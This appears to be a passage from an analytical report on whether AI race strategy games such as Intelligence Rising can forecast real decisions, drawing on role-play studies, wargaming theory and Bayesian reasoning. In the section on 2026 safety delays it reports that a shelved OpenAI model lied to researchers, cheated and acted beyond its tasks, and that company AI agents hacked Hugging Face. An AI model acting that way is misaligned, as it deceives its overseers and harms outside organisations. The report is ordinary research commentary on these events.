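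An organiser of Intelligence Rising might want to test five changes, such as giving governments more policy actions or letting secret projects leak. Two hundred automated runs of the original game and of each variant would total 1,200. Each comparison would have a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. Testing even one large effect with people could take 78 sessions, so it would be very useful to know beforehand which changes look promising.

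In these tests, models can react to changes that shouldn't matter. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tested models on forecasting events in a simulated world, sometimes after editing the information they received. Placebo edits shifted the forecasts as much as real ones did. An organiser should therefore include a placebo version of the game, perhaps one that only renames a company. If the new name changes the rate of broken treaties by 15 points, a 15-point change under a new inspection rule is little evidence that the rule itself had an effect.

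Researchers can also hold everything fixed except the factor they are studying, more exactly than any facilitator could when repeating a session with human players. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the model receives the same nine rounds of escalating history every time and decides only the tenth, while the researchers vary the language of the prompt. Any systematic difference in the final decision must then come from the language. A similar test for an AI race could give a model identical histories up to the last turn, then vary whether the rival has agreed to wait before deploying RTAI.

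The organiser would then repeat the tests with several models. If all of them cheat less when inspections are likely, the rule is a good candidate for an experiment with people. If only one does, the effect probably has more to do with that model than with the rule.

A change to a game that has no effect on models could still matter to people. For example, players in the last-minute negotiations of Intelligence Rising may be tired as well as short of time, whereas a model doesn't get tired and can write a treaty in seconds. An organiser who wanted to know whether an extra hour would produce better agreements would still have to run the game with people.

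## Have repeated role-plays predicted real decisions?

Researchers have checked some role-plays with human players against real decisions. The cases were pay disputes and business deals rather than races to build AI, but they show how well role-play can forecast under fairly good conditions.

In about 1999, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played how generating companies would behave in a new wholesale market. They ignored the result because it was so different from what they expected. One of the company's managers later admitted that the exercise "had already foretold the future". A remembered success is weak evidence, since people rarely tell stories about role-plays that were wrong. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) therefore used the same six conflicts to compare role-play with unaided judgement and with forecasts by experts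 in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions.

### Six real conflicts

One of the six was a strike by nurses whose employer had offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given junior doctors. Each role-play group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players read their own role first and then a description of the dispute. They met in character, could talk privately, and had to accept the mediator if they had not agreed within 30 minutes. At the end, they matched their group's decision to one of three listed options. Eighteen of the 22 groups chose the settlement the real parties had reached.

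Each group counted as one forecast, and 82% of the role-play forecasts for this conflict were correct. The game theorists and the people using unaided judgement read the same description and chose from the same list, but did not role-play.

| Conflict | Random guess | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play | Role-play groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% | 14 |
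| A manufacturer proposes a commercial partnership | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% | 12 |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% | 10 |
| Steel executives consider buying new plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% | 17 |
| A drug company's board decides on a disputed drug | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% | 83 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% | 22 |
| Average of the six conflicts | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% | |

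In total, 933 people took part in 158 role-plays, 290 people made 207 unaided forecasts, and 21 game theorists made 99 forecasts. The unaided forecasts were hardly better than picking an option at random. Role-play forecasts were right more than twice as often as unaided ones, although most of the players were university students with no special knowledge of the conflict.

In five of the six conflicts, most role-play groups reached the real decision. The exception was the artists' protest, in which the government gave in to the artists' demands. Only four of the 14 groups reached that decision, though nine others reached a similar one. A forecaster relying on those groups would have expected the artists to gain something, but probably not everything they asked for.

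Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, extended the test to eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. The *International Journal of Forecasting* published both studies, this one in 2005. Of 105 role-play forecasts, 62% were right, compared with 31% for game theorists and 32% for students using unaided judgement. If the five older conflicts are those from the first study, excluding the drug company one, only about 30 of the role-plays were new, and around 60% of those were right. The first result therefore doesn't seem to have been a fluke of the original conflicts.

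Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also compares role-play with structured analogies, a method in which people forecast from similar past conflicts. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 45% of the time. The experts were surprised that expertise did not appear to affect accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for AI strategy games, because most of their players have never worked in a government or run a company.

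The time allowed for a role-play may matter more than the players' expertise. For two of the nurses' strike role-plays, Green used people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. Both groups negotiated for an hour and a half, longer than the students usually took, without reaching an agreement. When Green stopped them and asked what would have happened next, both chose the real settlement. If Green had recorded only agreements reached during the session, both runs would have counted as failed negotiations. Intelligence Rising also has a time limit, so some of its failed last-minute talks might have succeeded with another hour.

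### How strong is this evidence?

The 158 role-plays cover only six conflicts. Running the nurses' strike another hundred times would give a better estimate of how often groups reach that settlement, but no further evidence about whether role-play works for other disputes. If the six conflicts were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval would be about 43% to 84% for role-play's average accuracy, and about 15 to 56 percentage points for its average advantage over unaided judgement. That is good evidence of an advantage, but its size is very uncertain.

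The drug company case also differs from the others because every player was a member of the company's board and nobody represented the consumers. It accounts for more than half of the groups, but it doesn't dominate the result because Green's average is unweighted. *Role Play Works* reports that without this case, role-play was right 61% of the time, game theorists 28% and unaided judges 27%.

The list of options made the task easier for all three methods, because the real decision was always on it. Players who would have invented a fourth way to end the nurses' strike had to choose the nearest of three. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it probably exaggerates how accurate role-play would be in forecasts made without a list. In an AI race, the decision that matters may be one that nobody has thought to list.

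The researchers also knew what had happened, and a description written with hindsight can hint at the answer by emphasising the facts that turned out to be important. Green asked the nurses' principal negotiator to check the account of the strike, and a professor who had worked at British Steel to check the steel case, but they presumably knew the outcomes too. The best reply is that the unaided judges read the same descriptions, and should have done much better than 28% if these had revealed the answers. The judges did well only on the nurses' strike.

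Hindsight could also have influenced which conflicts the researchers chose. Unaided judges were right only 5% of the time about each of the artists and the commercial partnership, far below a random guess, so those outcomes must have been surprising. Surprising conflicts make interesting test cases, but including many of them makes unaided judgement look worse than it usually is. Role-play's advantage might be smaller on a random sample of disputes.

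The *International Journal of Forecasting* published several responses to the first study. *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), a commentary by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, argues that the design was biased in favour of the game theorists and that role-play's advantage over them is probably larger than the study found. The game theorists did have some benefits, since they could take as long as they liked and revise their answers. But Armstrong was not a neutral judge, because he and his colleagues had collected 119 of the 158 role-plays in earlier research.

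In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied that the commentators' concerns did not threaten the conclusion that forecasters should prefer role-play. That seems right for disputes like these six. The game theorists' poor results matter less for AI strategy games, because few people would ask a game theorist to predict a race for RTAI without help. Ordinary expert judgement is a more relevant comparison. Green's thesis found that experts who used no formal method were right about a third of the time, so role-play looks useful by that comparison too.

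### From a nurses' strike to an AI race

Each of these conflicts involved a few parties who were about to make one decision. In the nurses' strike, two sides had to settle a pay claim, and the role-play ended when they did. But a run of Intelligence Rising covers several turns, each dependent on the earlier ones. If role-play predicted each decision correctly 64% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all five decisions in a sequence right only about 11% of the time.

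Green's players also took on roles that already existed. A student playing a union negotiator can draw on common knowledge of what unions want and how strikes end. Nobody has run a company that was about to deploy RTAI, so players have to guess, perhaps accurately, how the power and danger would affect such a person.

Another difference is that Green's role-plays had almost no adjudication. If both sides accepted a pay rise, that was the outcome, with no dice roll to decide whether it worked. In Intelligence Rising, the players may decide to steal a model or nationalise a company, but the rules and the facilitator determine what happens next, so the result could be wrong even if the players behaved exactly like real leaders.

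The real outcomes in Green's studies were known, so researchers could see which role-plays had failed to predict them. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) reports that role-play predicts best when two conflicting parties are responding to a large change. An AI race involves large changes, but it has more than two parties.

Some parts of Intelligence Rising are closer to Green's conflicts than others. When the US government asks Alphabet to develop autonomous weapons, two parties with familiar interests negotiate over one decision, much like the union and the employer. If 15 of 20 groups reached a deal in that negotiation, Green's results would be a reason to take the outcome seriously. They provide much less support for a finding about who attacks whom on the final turn.

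### Which patterns can events contradict?

Events since the runs of Intelligence Rising ended in July 2024 provide a second kind of check. The facilitators published their findings in February 2025, so they could not have fitted them to events in 2026, a protection against hindsight that was missing for Green's conflicts.

Most of the patterns are too vague to test this way. If the pattern is that players "often" deceive each other, one company's behavior can't contradict it and can barely support it. Even a pattern with a number may need many years of evidence. For example, China seized Taiwan's chip factories in about a third of the most recent runs. If a run covers eight years and the risk is constant, the chance of no seizure in the first two years is about 90%, so two years without one would be very weak evidence about whether the pattern holds.

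The finding that no team delayed deploying RTAI over imminent safety concerns is much more precise. A company that delayed deployment for that reason would clearly contradict it. Several companies have since delayed AI models for safety reasons, but those cases contradict the finding only if the models count as RTAI and the safety concerns count as imminent.

### The safety delays of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI had expected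 it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News also covered the announcement in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

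OpenAI had other reasons to slow down besides the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other organisations. OpenAI also slowed the release of a model called Astra because of its "critical" cybersecurity capabilities. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company had not said when it would resume its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

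These decisions are evidence against the pessimistic view of companies that many players seem to have. Both companies had close rivals, and both gave up some time for safety. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. The delay also conflicts with another pattern in the game, in which companies racing for RTAI either ignore safety until the very end or try to get governments to pay for it. Anthropic paid for this delay itself, before training the model rather than just before deploying it.

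However, none of these models was RTAI, so no company had to give up a decisive advantage. OpenAI's customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, a very capable model launched earlier in September, and the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving GPT-6.1 also made commercial sense, because few businesses want an agent that lies to them and opens apps without permission.

Anthropic's decision looks more like the early pauses in some runs of Intelligence Rising than like a last-minute delay, except that Anthropic acted alone. On this reading, the events of 2026 are consistent with the game, because companies can be somewhat cautious while the prize is still distant.

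The length of the delay matters too. A turn in the game lasts two years, so a team that waits until the next turn gives its rivals two years to catch up. Players couldn't choose a delay as short as six weeks, which is about 6% of a turn, and some of those who refused to wait might have accepted one. The game may therefore show only that nobody would wait two years, which is much less surprising than nobody being willing to wait at all.

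Even if delays of ordinary models did count, a few would not show that companies delay often. The runs are compatible with a delay rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, ten model releases would include at least one delay about half the time. News reports are also a poor way to estimate the rate, because companies rarely announce that they considered a delay and decided against it.

These cases count against a broad lesson that a player might easily take from the game, that a company in a race will never slow down for safety. They do not test the narrower finding about RTAI, and how the same companies would behave with RTAI within reach is still unknown.

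### Theft and rogue agents

The game's pattern of frequent theft is harder to check than its pattern of delay, because successful thieves keep quiet and companies may not notice a theft or may not report it. So although a confirmed theft would support the pattern, a lack of confirmed thefts would be only weak evidence against it.

Anthropic's announcement is a little first-hand evidence of how companies protect themselves. Anthropic put off training a model partly to protect its weights, whereas some players lost their research late in a run because they had never secured it. Amodei wrote that there was no credible concern that an incident had already occurred. So at least one leading company took theft more seriously than many players did. The announcement doesn't show whether the new security would stop a determined state, or whether other companies are as careful.

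The attack on Hugging Face shows how easily an event can count as either a success or a failure for the game. Coded as a cyberattack by an AI company, it looks like a correct prediction, since cyber operations occur constantly in the game. But governments and companies order those operations, whereas in this attack a company's own AI agents went rogue. None of the 25 reported trends describes that, and the game's main danger from the AI itself comes from the safety roll at the end. On a stricter coding, the game failed to predict one of the most notable AI incidents of the period.

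An analyst can avoid this problem by writing down, before the event, what will count as a match between the game and the real decision. Anyone who compares them afterwards already knows which definition would make the game look accurate.

### A timeline that turned out to be right

The facilitators' favourite example of accuracy is the speed of AI progress. They had deliberately exaggerated it, partly to make an impression on players and partly so that RTAI could arrive within a few turns, while the countries and their rivalries were still familiar. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later judged the technology tree designed in 2020 a "surprisingly reasonable approximation" of progress through to 2024.

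The designers deserve credit for this, but the speed was an assumption they built into the technology tree before anyone played. Players could speed research up or slow it down by moving their research capacity around, but only within a tree that made rapid progress possible. All 43 runs shared that tree, so its accuracy counts as one successful guess, not 43.

The guess was also partly lucky, since it assumed faster progress than the designers actually expected. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which both experts and professional forecasters underestimated progress on every AI benchmark that could be checked by 2024 or 2025. When nearly all forecasts are too slow, someone who exaggerates for dramatic effect can easily come closer to the truth. The designers' success with this guess doesn't mean they will be right about the next five years.

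An accurate timeline makes the game more useful. If AI had progressed much more slowly than in the game, real governments would have had more time to respond, so a finding that governments fall behind would be less relevant. But the timeline could be right even if the players behaved unrealistically. We could know that AI will soon be able to automate research and still not know whether China would attack a company that was about to do it.

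Other assumptions were less accurate. The game concentrated on large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that startups later developed many of the most innovative systems. The designers chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last. Outside startups appeared only as sudden events that the facilitator introduced.

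This affects the comparison with 2026, because the companies that delayed their models were OpenAI and Anthropic. A team playing Microsoft was at best an indirect stand-in for OpenAI, and no standard team represented Anthropic. Players might have been more willing to delay RTAI if they had played a company that presents itself as unusually concerned about safety. Or they might have decided that such a company should develop it first.

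## Can a frequency across runs be read as a probability in the world?

In March 2025, Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that an AI race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that this is "exactly what we're seeing right now". The pattern comes from the game Intelligence Rising, where a new president often abandons earlier agreements, but the quote refers to the real White House. Specialists disagree about when it makes sense to draw conclusions about the world from the game in this way.

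### Patterns as evidence about the world

Axios took the same step when it reported that the games validate alarm about runaway competition. The games' designers, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, lean the same way in the abstract of their journal article. They place the findings in a "simulated environment" but hope to provide "valuable foresight" for policymakers and industry leaders.

They have reasons for thinking that the game resembles reality. Very few companies and states have much power over AI development, they argue, so a game with four teams can produce fairly plausible stories about a global problem, and adding more actors might change little. Most of the players also know the field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, citing earlier work by Gruetzemacher, add that games are among the most feasible techniques for anticipating AI futures, but feasible techniques can still be inaccurate.

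Running the game also changed what the facilitators believe about the world. In the 2024 version of their paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that their concerns about the consequences of a race, particularly direct military conflict, had "grown significantly". They had become more willing to accept China winning, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They may have changed their minds because they took the sessions as evidence of how states behave, or because they noticed a danger they had overlooked. The frequency of an outcome matters in the first case, but a single run can be enough for a facilitator to notice an overlooked danger.

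### Patterns as hypotheses to test elsewhere

In *An Introduction to Wargaming and Its Uses*, Perla and Barrett (1985) noted that people in the defence community increasingly said "We proved that in the wargame". They regard a wargame as a source of questions, which researchers can often answer through analysis or military exercises, and recommend using games to "investigate processes, not calculate outcomes". On this view, the broken agreements in Intelligence Rising would raise a question, such as whether a company could hide a banned training run, which researchers would answer by studying data centres and inspections.

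Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, reached a similar view in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006). He calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative", meaning that a game can at best indicate what might happen in a situation and which causes might lead to which effects. He wants analysts to work out which decisions and rulings produced an event, because a bare list of events from a simulation is meaningless.

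Rubel describes a military organisation that pooled the results of many games and gave more weight to results that emerged more often. Rubel sees potential in the idea but found serious faults in how the organisation applied it. The system collected senior experts' comments instead of the players' decisions and the results of those decisions. The same experts also tended to attend one game after another, so one person could create a recurring finding by repeating the same view at each game.

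Counting events instead of opinions can also mislead. Rubel imagines two games in which several ships of the same type sink, which makes the ship look vulnerable. In one, the umpires assessed the ship's defences closely. In the other, which was about communications, they sank ships on purpose to see how commanders would report and respond to the losses. Rubel recommends combining lessons about a problem from different games without attaching significance to "the number of times something happens".

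Rubel makes an exception that is useful for AI strategy games. In a game about command and control, the battle is imaginary, but officers really do pass messages and make decisions. If researchers repeat a simple game of this kind many times, their records of that activity are valid statistical data. Similarly, players of Intelligence Rising have to agree on a text in a few minutes, so how often they succeed is a fact about people under time pressure. However, they aren't risking an actual company or country when they break the agreement afterwards.

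RAND tried to build repetition into a crisis game near the end of the Cold War. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a design that let researchers record the play, change a key variable and run the game again. Niblack and Kanter presented their hypotheses as tentative.

### Surprises that need only one run

The economist Thomas Schelling valued games for a different reason. He defended crisis games in a series of drafts that circulated inside RAND in 1964, according to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). He returned to the subject in a 1987 essay, "The Role of War Games and Exercises", which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes at length.

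In the essay, Schelling grants that games motivate people and let them try policies they wouldn't yet propose seriously, but he thinks neither makes games different in principle from ordinary analysis. The difference, he argues, comes from an "impossibility theorem" that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". A player on another team can supply an item for that list by making a move.

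One run is enough to show officials a possibility they had missed. Suppose American officials have planned for China to steal an AI model but have never considered that China might then publish it. If a Chinese team publishes a stolen model in one run, the officials know about the possibility. They learn nothing new about what is possible when another team does it in a later run.

Rubel gives the example of the wargame in which Japanese naval staff played through their plan for the Battle of Midway. The umpires revived a Japanese carrier that had been sunk when a dice roll gave American bombers a very improbable hit. Rubel defends the decision because the hit was so unlikely, though historians often cite it as a sign of overconfidence. Somebody also asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was raiding Midway. The planners seem to have ignored the question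 because their plan depended on surprise, and this was the more serious mistake. American carriers did ambush the fleet. A count of outcomes would not have shown this danger, since apparently nobody played the ambush out, but the question alone was a good reason to send more search planes.

In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) later suggested another benefit that doesn't depend on counting. They argue that games give players "synthetic experience", which prepares them to ask critical questions even if the real crisis differs from the game. They acknowledge that this doesn't always work. A 2004 game did not seem to help the US Federal Emergency Management Agency respond to Hurricane Katrina.

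### Eight broken agreements out of ten

Schelling's and Perla's reasons for playing games would hold even if the frequencies were worthless. Anyone who reads the frequencies as evidence about the world needs a further argument, and Bayes' rule shows how strong it must be. The rule compares how well two hypotheses, A and B, predict a result:

new odds of A over B = old odds × (probability of the result if A is true / probability of the result if B is true)

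The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose players sign ten agreements over a series of runs and break eight (all numbers here are invented). An analyst wants to know whether real agreements about AI would be fragile, breaking 80% of the time, or robust, breaking 30% of the time. A game "tracks the world" if its agreements break as often as real ones would. In such a game, the chance that exactly eight of ten agreements break is 30.2% if real agreements are fragile and 0.14% if they are robust. The likelihood ratio is about 200 to 1 in favour of fragility, so an analyst who began with even odds should now be more than 99% sure that real agreements are fragile.

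But the rules and players might lead to broken agreements 80% of the time whatever real agreements are like. The chance of eight broken agreements in ten is then 30.2% under both hypotheses. The ratio is 1, so the result doesn't help the analyst choose between them.

The analyst doesn't know which of these descriptions fits the game, and so has to average them. With a 20% chance that the game tracks the world, the probability of the result is:

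- if real agreements are fragile: 0.2 × 30.2% + 0.8 × 30.2% = 30.2%
- if real agreements are robust: 0.2 × 0.14% + 0.8 × 30.2% = 24.2%

The ratio is now about 1.25, which raises even odds to a 56% chance that real agreements are fragile. The result has lost nearly all its value as evidence, because a biased game is just as likely to produce eight broken agreements as a fragile world is.

More runs barely change this. If the analyst sees 80 of 100 agreements break, it becomes almost impossible that the game tracks a world of robust agreements. But a biased game would still produce that result, so the ratio can never rise above a ceiling:

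highest possible ratio = 1 / (1 − t)

Here t is the chance that the game tracks the world. If t is 20%, the ratio can be at most 1.25. Even five agreements, four of them broken, give a ratio of only 1.23.

| Chance that the game tracks the world | Ratio after 8 of 10 break | Ceiling with unlimited runs | Most that even odds can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 50% | 1.99 | 2 | 67% |
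| 80% | 4.9 | 5 | 83% |
| 90% | 9.6 | 10 | 91% |
| 100% | 209 | None | Close to 100% |

An analyst who starts at even odds needs a likelihood ratio of 9 to reach 90% confidence, which requires already being about 89% sure that the game reflects the real world. The analyst's reasons for being that sure matter far more than the number of runs.

### Why repetition leaves the bias in place

Some features of a game change from run to run, such as the dice and the players' moods, and repetition averages these out. Rubel recalls a Naval War College student who protested, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" after a small fleet beat a larger one thanks to four or five lucky rolls, each with a 20% chance of success. Five such rolls in a row should happen about three times in 10,000, so over a thousand games these flukes would hardly affect the average. But if the true chance of a hit was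 5% instead of 20%, all thousand games would contain the same error, and their average would be wrong.

The people who build a game can introduce a large bias of this kind. In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists both studied how nuclear weapons would affect war and international politics. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in the resulting games, while the social scientists showed restraint. If each division had played a hundred times, each could have reported a fairly precise rate of nuclear use, but at least one of those rates would have been wrong for real leaders.

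A facilitator's instructions can have a similar effect. Schelling observes in *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory* that organisers may encourage players to act as they believe a country would act, or as they believe it ought to. If the facilitator of an AI game encourages every group to play China as they believe it ought to act, treaties may hold in run after run because of that instruction.

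A well-run game can still be biased. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports a working definition of validity that a group of experienced wargamers adopted but called insufficient. The definition requires that the sponsor's objectives suit a game, that the play follow the design, that the reporting be honest and complete, and that the sponsor accept the game as valid. A game could meet all of these conditions and still produce broken agreements far more often than they occur in the world.

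Downes-Martin and colleagues also identify three risk factors present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected precise replication. Downes-Martin and colleagues think wargaming shares these risks, though this doesn't prove anyone has been dishonest. An honest facilitator who expects AI companies to race could still be misled, because a run that ends in a race will seem to need less explanation than one that doesn't.

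### What would make a pattern stronger evidence

A second game with different designers, rules and players would add more evidence than another hundred runs of the first. If three games each have an independent 20% chance of tracking the world, and agreements usually break in all three, their ceilings multiply to about 1.95 (1.25³). A single game would need a 49% chance to reach the same ceiling. But if all three designers took their assumptions from the same papers, the games might all be wrong for the same reason, and the ceiling could stay close to 1.25. Players' trouble with last-minute diplomacy is a promising pattern because it appears in quite different games, though all of them had short sessions.

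Another reason to trust a pattern would be that its mechanism also appears outside the game. In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the Naval War College repeatedly indicated that a fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines would need bases on Pacific islands along the way. Rubel writes that the US Navy still took many years to give up the idea of sailing there directly from Pearl Harbor. Officers who doubted the games could have checked the mechanism by comparing the distance with their ships' range.

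Researchers could look for a similar check on broken AI agreements in the history of arms control. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. That case makes secret cheating on a weakly monitored AI treaty more believable. To learn how common such cheating is, researchers would also have to study the treaties that states kept. As early as 1964, RAND's *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) looked for common patterns of action in three gaming experiments and compared the escalation of violence in games with escalation in real crises.

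Successful predictions would raise the ceiling most directly. Suppose a game that tracks the world predicts real decisions correctly three times out of four, and one that doesn't is right one time in four. Each correct prediction then triples the odds that the game tracks the world, and each wrong one divides them by three. Three correct predictions in a row would raise the chance that the game tracks the world from 20% to 87%, and the ceiling from 1.25 to 7.75. But the predictions have to be about similar decisions, so Green's success in predicting pay disputes and business deals with role-plays does little to raise the ceiling for the final turn of a race for RTAI.

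A result can also be strong evidence if it goes against a game's known bias. Suppose only three of the ten agreements break, in a game where 80% would break if it didn't track the world. A game with that bias would give this result less than 0.1% of the time. Even with only a 20% chance that the game tracks the world, the result favours robust agreements by about 70 to 1. The analyst has to know the direction of the bias beforehand, which is often difficult. For example, the absence of last-minute safety delays in Intelligence Rising goes against the game's bias only if the players acted on their own worries about AI and not on their idea of a reckless executive.

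### Experts are biased too

A supporter of these games could object that this standard is too strict. Policymakers who ignore the games will probably rely on expert forecasts, which are also biased. The 20% is also invented, and someone who thinks a game has a 60% chance of tracking the world can accept a ratio of up to 2.5.

The objection is right that experts deserve the same scrutiny. An expert who repeats a forecast in ten interviews hasn't provided ten pieces of evidence, and neither have ten runs with the same bias. But an expert's bias doesn't make a game more accurate. Forecasters also often answer questions that people can later score, so others can find and correct for their biases. That is how people learned that experts had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Nobody can score "defections are common" until real parties have signed some agreements about AI.

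Combining a game with expert opinion helps if their errors differ. Suppose the true chance that an agreement breaks is 60%, experts say 40%, and the agreement breaks in 80% of a game's runs. Averaging the experts' figure with the game's gives the right answer. But AI governance experts design and play many of these games. If they believe that treaties are fragile, they may write that belief into the rules and play accordingly. A policymaker who treats their forecast and the game's frequency as separate evidence would then count the same opinion twice.

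Experts can still use a game to learn what their own beliefs imply. An expert may think that governments act slowly, that companies hide their research and that rivals attack when desperate, without having considered what happens when all three are true at once. Playing the game can reveal a consequence of that combination. The expert can then examine the chain of events directly, however often it occurred in the game.

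### Using a run without counting it

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that a treaty restricting AI research will collapse within two years. At first the forecaster considers only the possibility that a government openly withdraws, and puts the chance of that at 10%. Then the forecaster watches a run of Intelligence Rising in which Microsoft signs a treaty and secretly continues the banned research.

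The forecaster now adds a second route to collapse and looks outside the game for evidence about it, such as how often companies have evaded similar rules and whether inspectors could tell what a data centre was doing. If that evidence suggests a 15% chance of collapse by this route, and the two routes are independent, the total chance of collapse is 23.5% (1 − 0.90 × 0.85). The forecaster got the idea for the second route from the run, but none of the numbers, so ten more runs in which a company cheats in the same way would not be a reason to change the 15%.

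A forecaster who adds only routes to failure will become too pessimistic. The same runs can show how a treaty might survive, for instance because states guarantee each other's autonomy, and the forecaster could look for evidence about that too.

The forecaster also has to guard against being swayed by a vivid game. Perla and McGrady think games are powerful because they make players more open to absorbing the experience, "for good or ill". In an experiment they describe, students read about George Washington becoming the first US president. Those who read a suspenseful version took longer to confirm that he had been, although they knew it perfectly well. Perla and McGrady admit that this "doesn't prove much", but if a few paragraphs can make readers hesitate over a fact they know, four hours of play could plausibly affect somebody's estimate of something uncertain.

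Their account of how Bill Clinton responded to *The Cobra Event*, a novel about bioterrorism, shows a sensible way to handle a vivid story. The novel alarmed him more than official reports had, and he asked US intelligence experts to assess how credible it was. The White House ran a wargame on biological terrorism at about the same time, in March 1998. After a special cabinet meeting in April, Clinton asked Congress to add $294 million to the counterterrorism budget. The novel and the game drew his attention to the danger, but he needed the experts to judge how likely it was.
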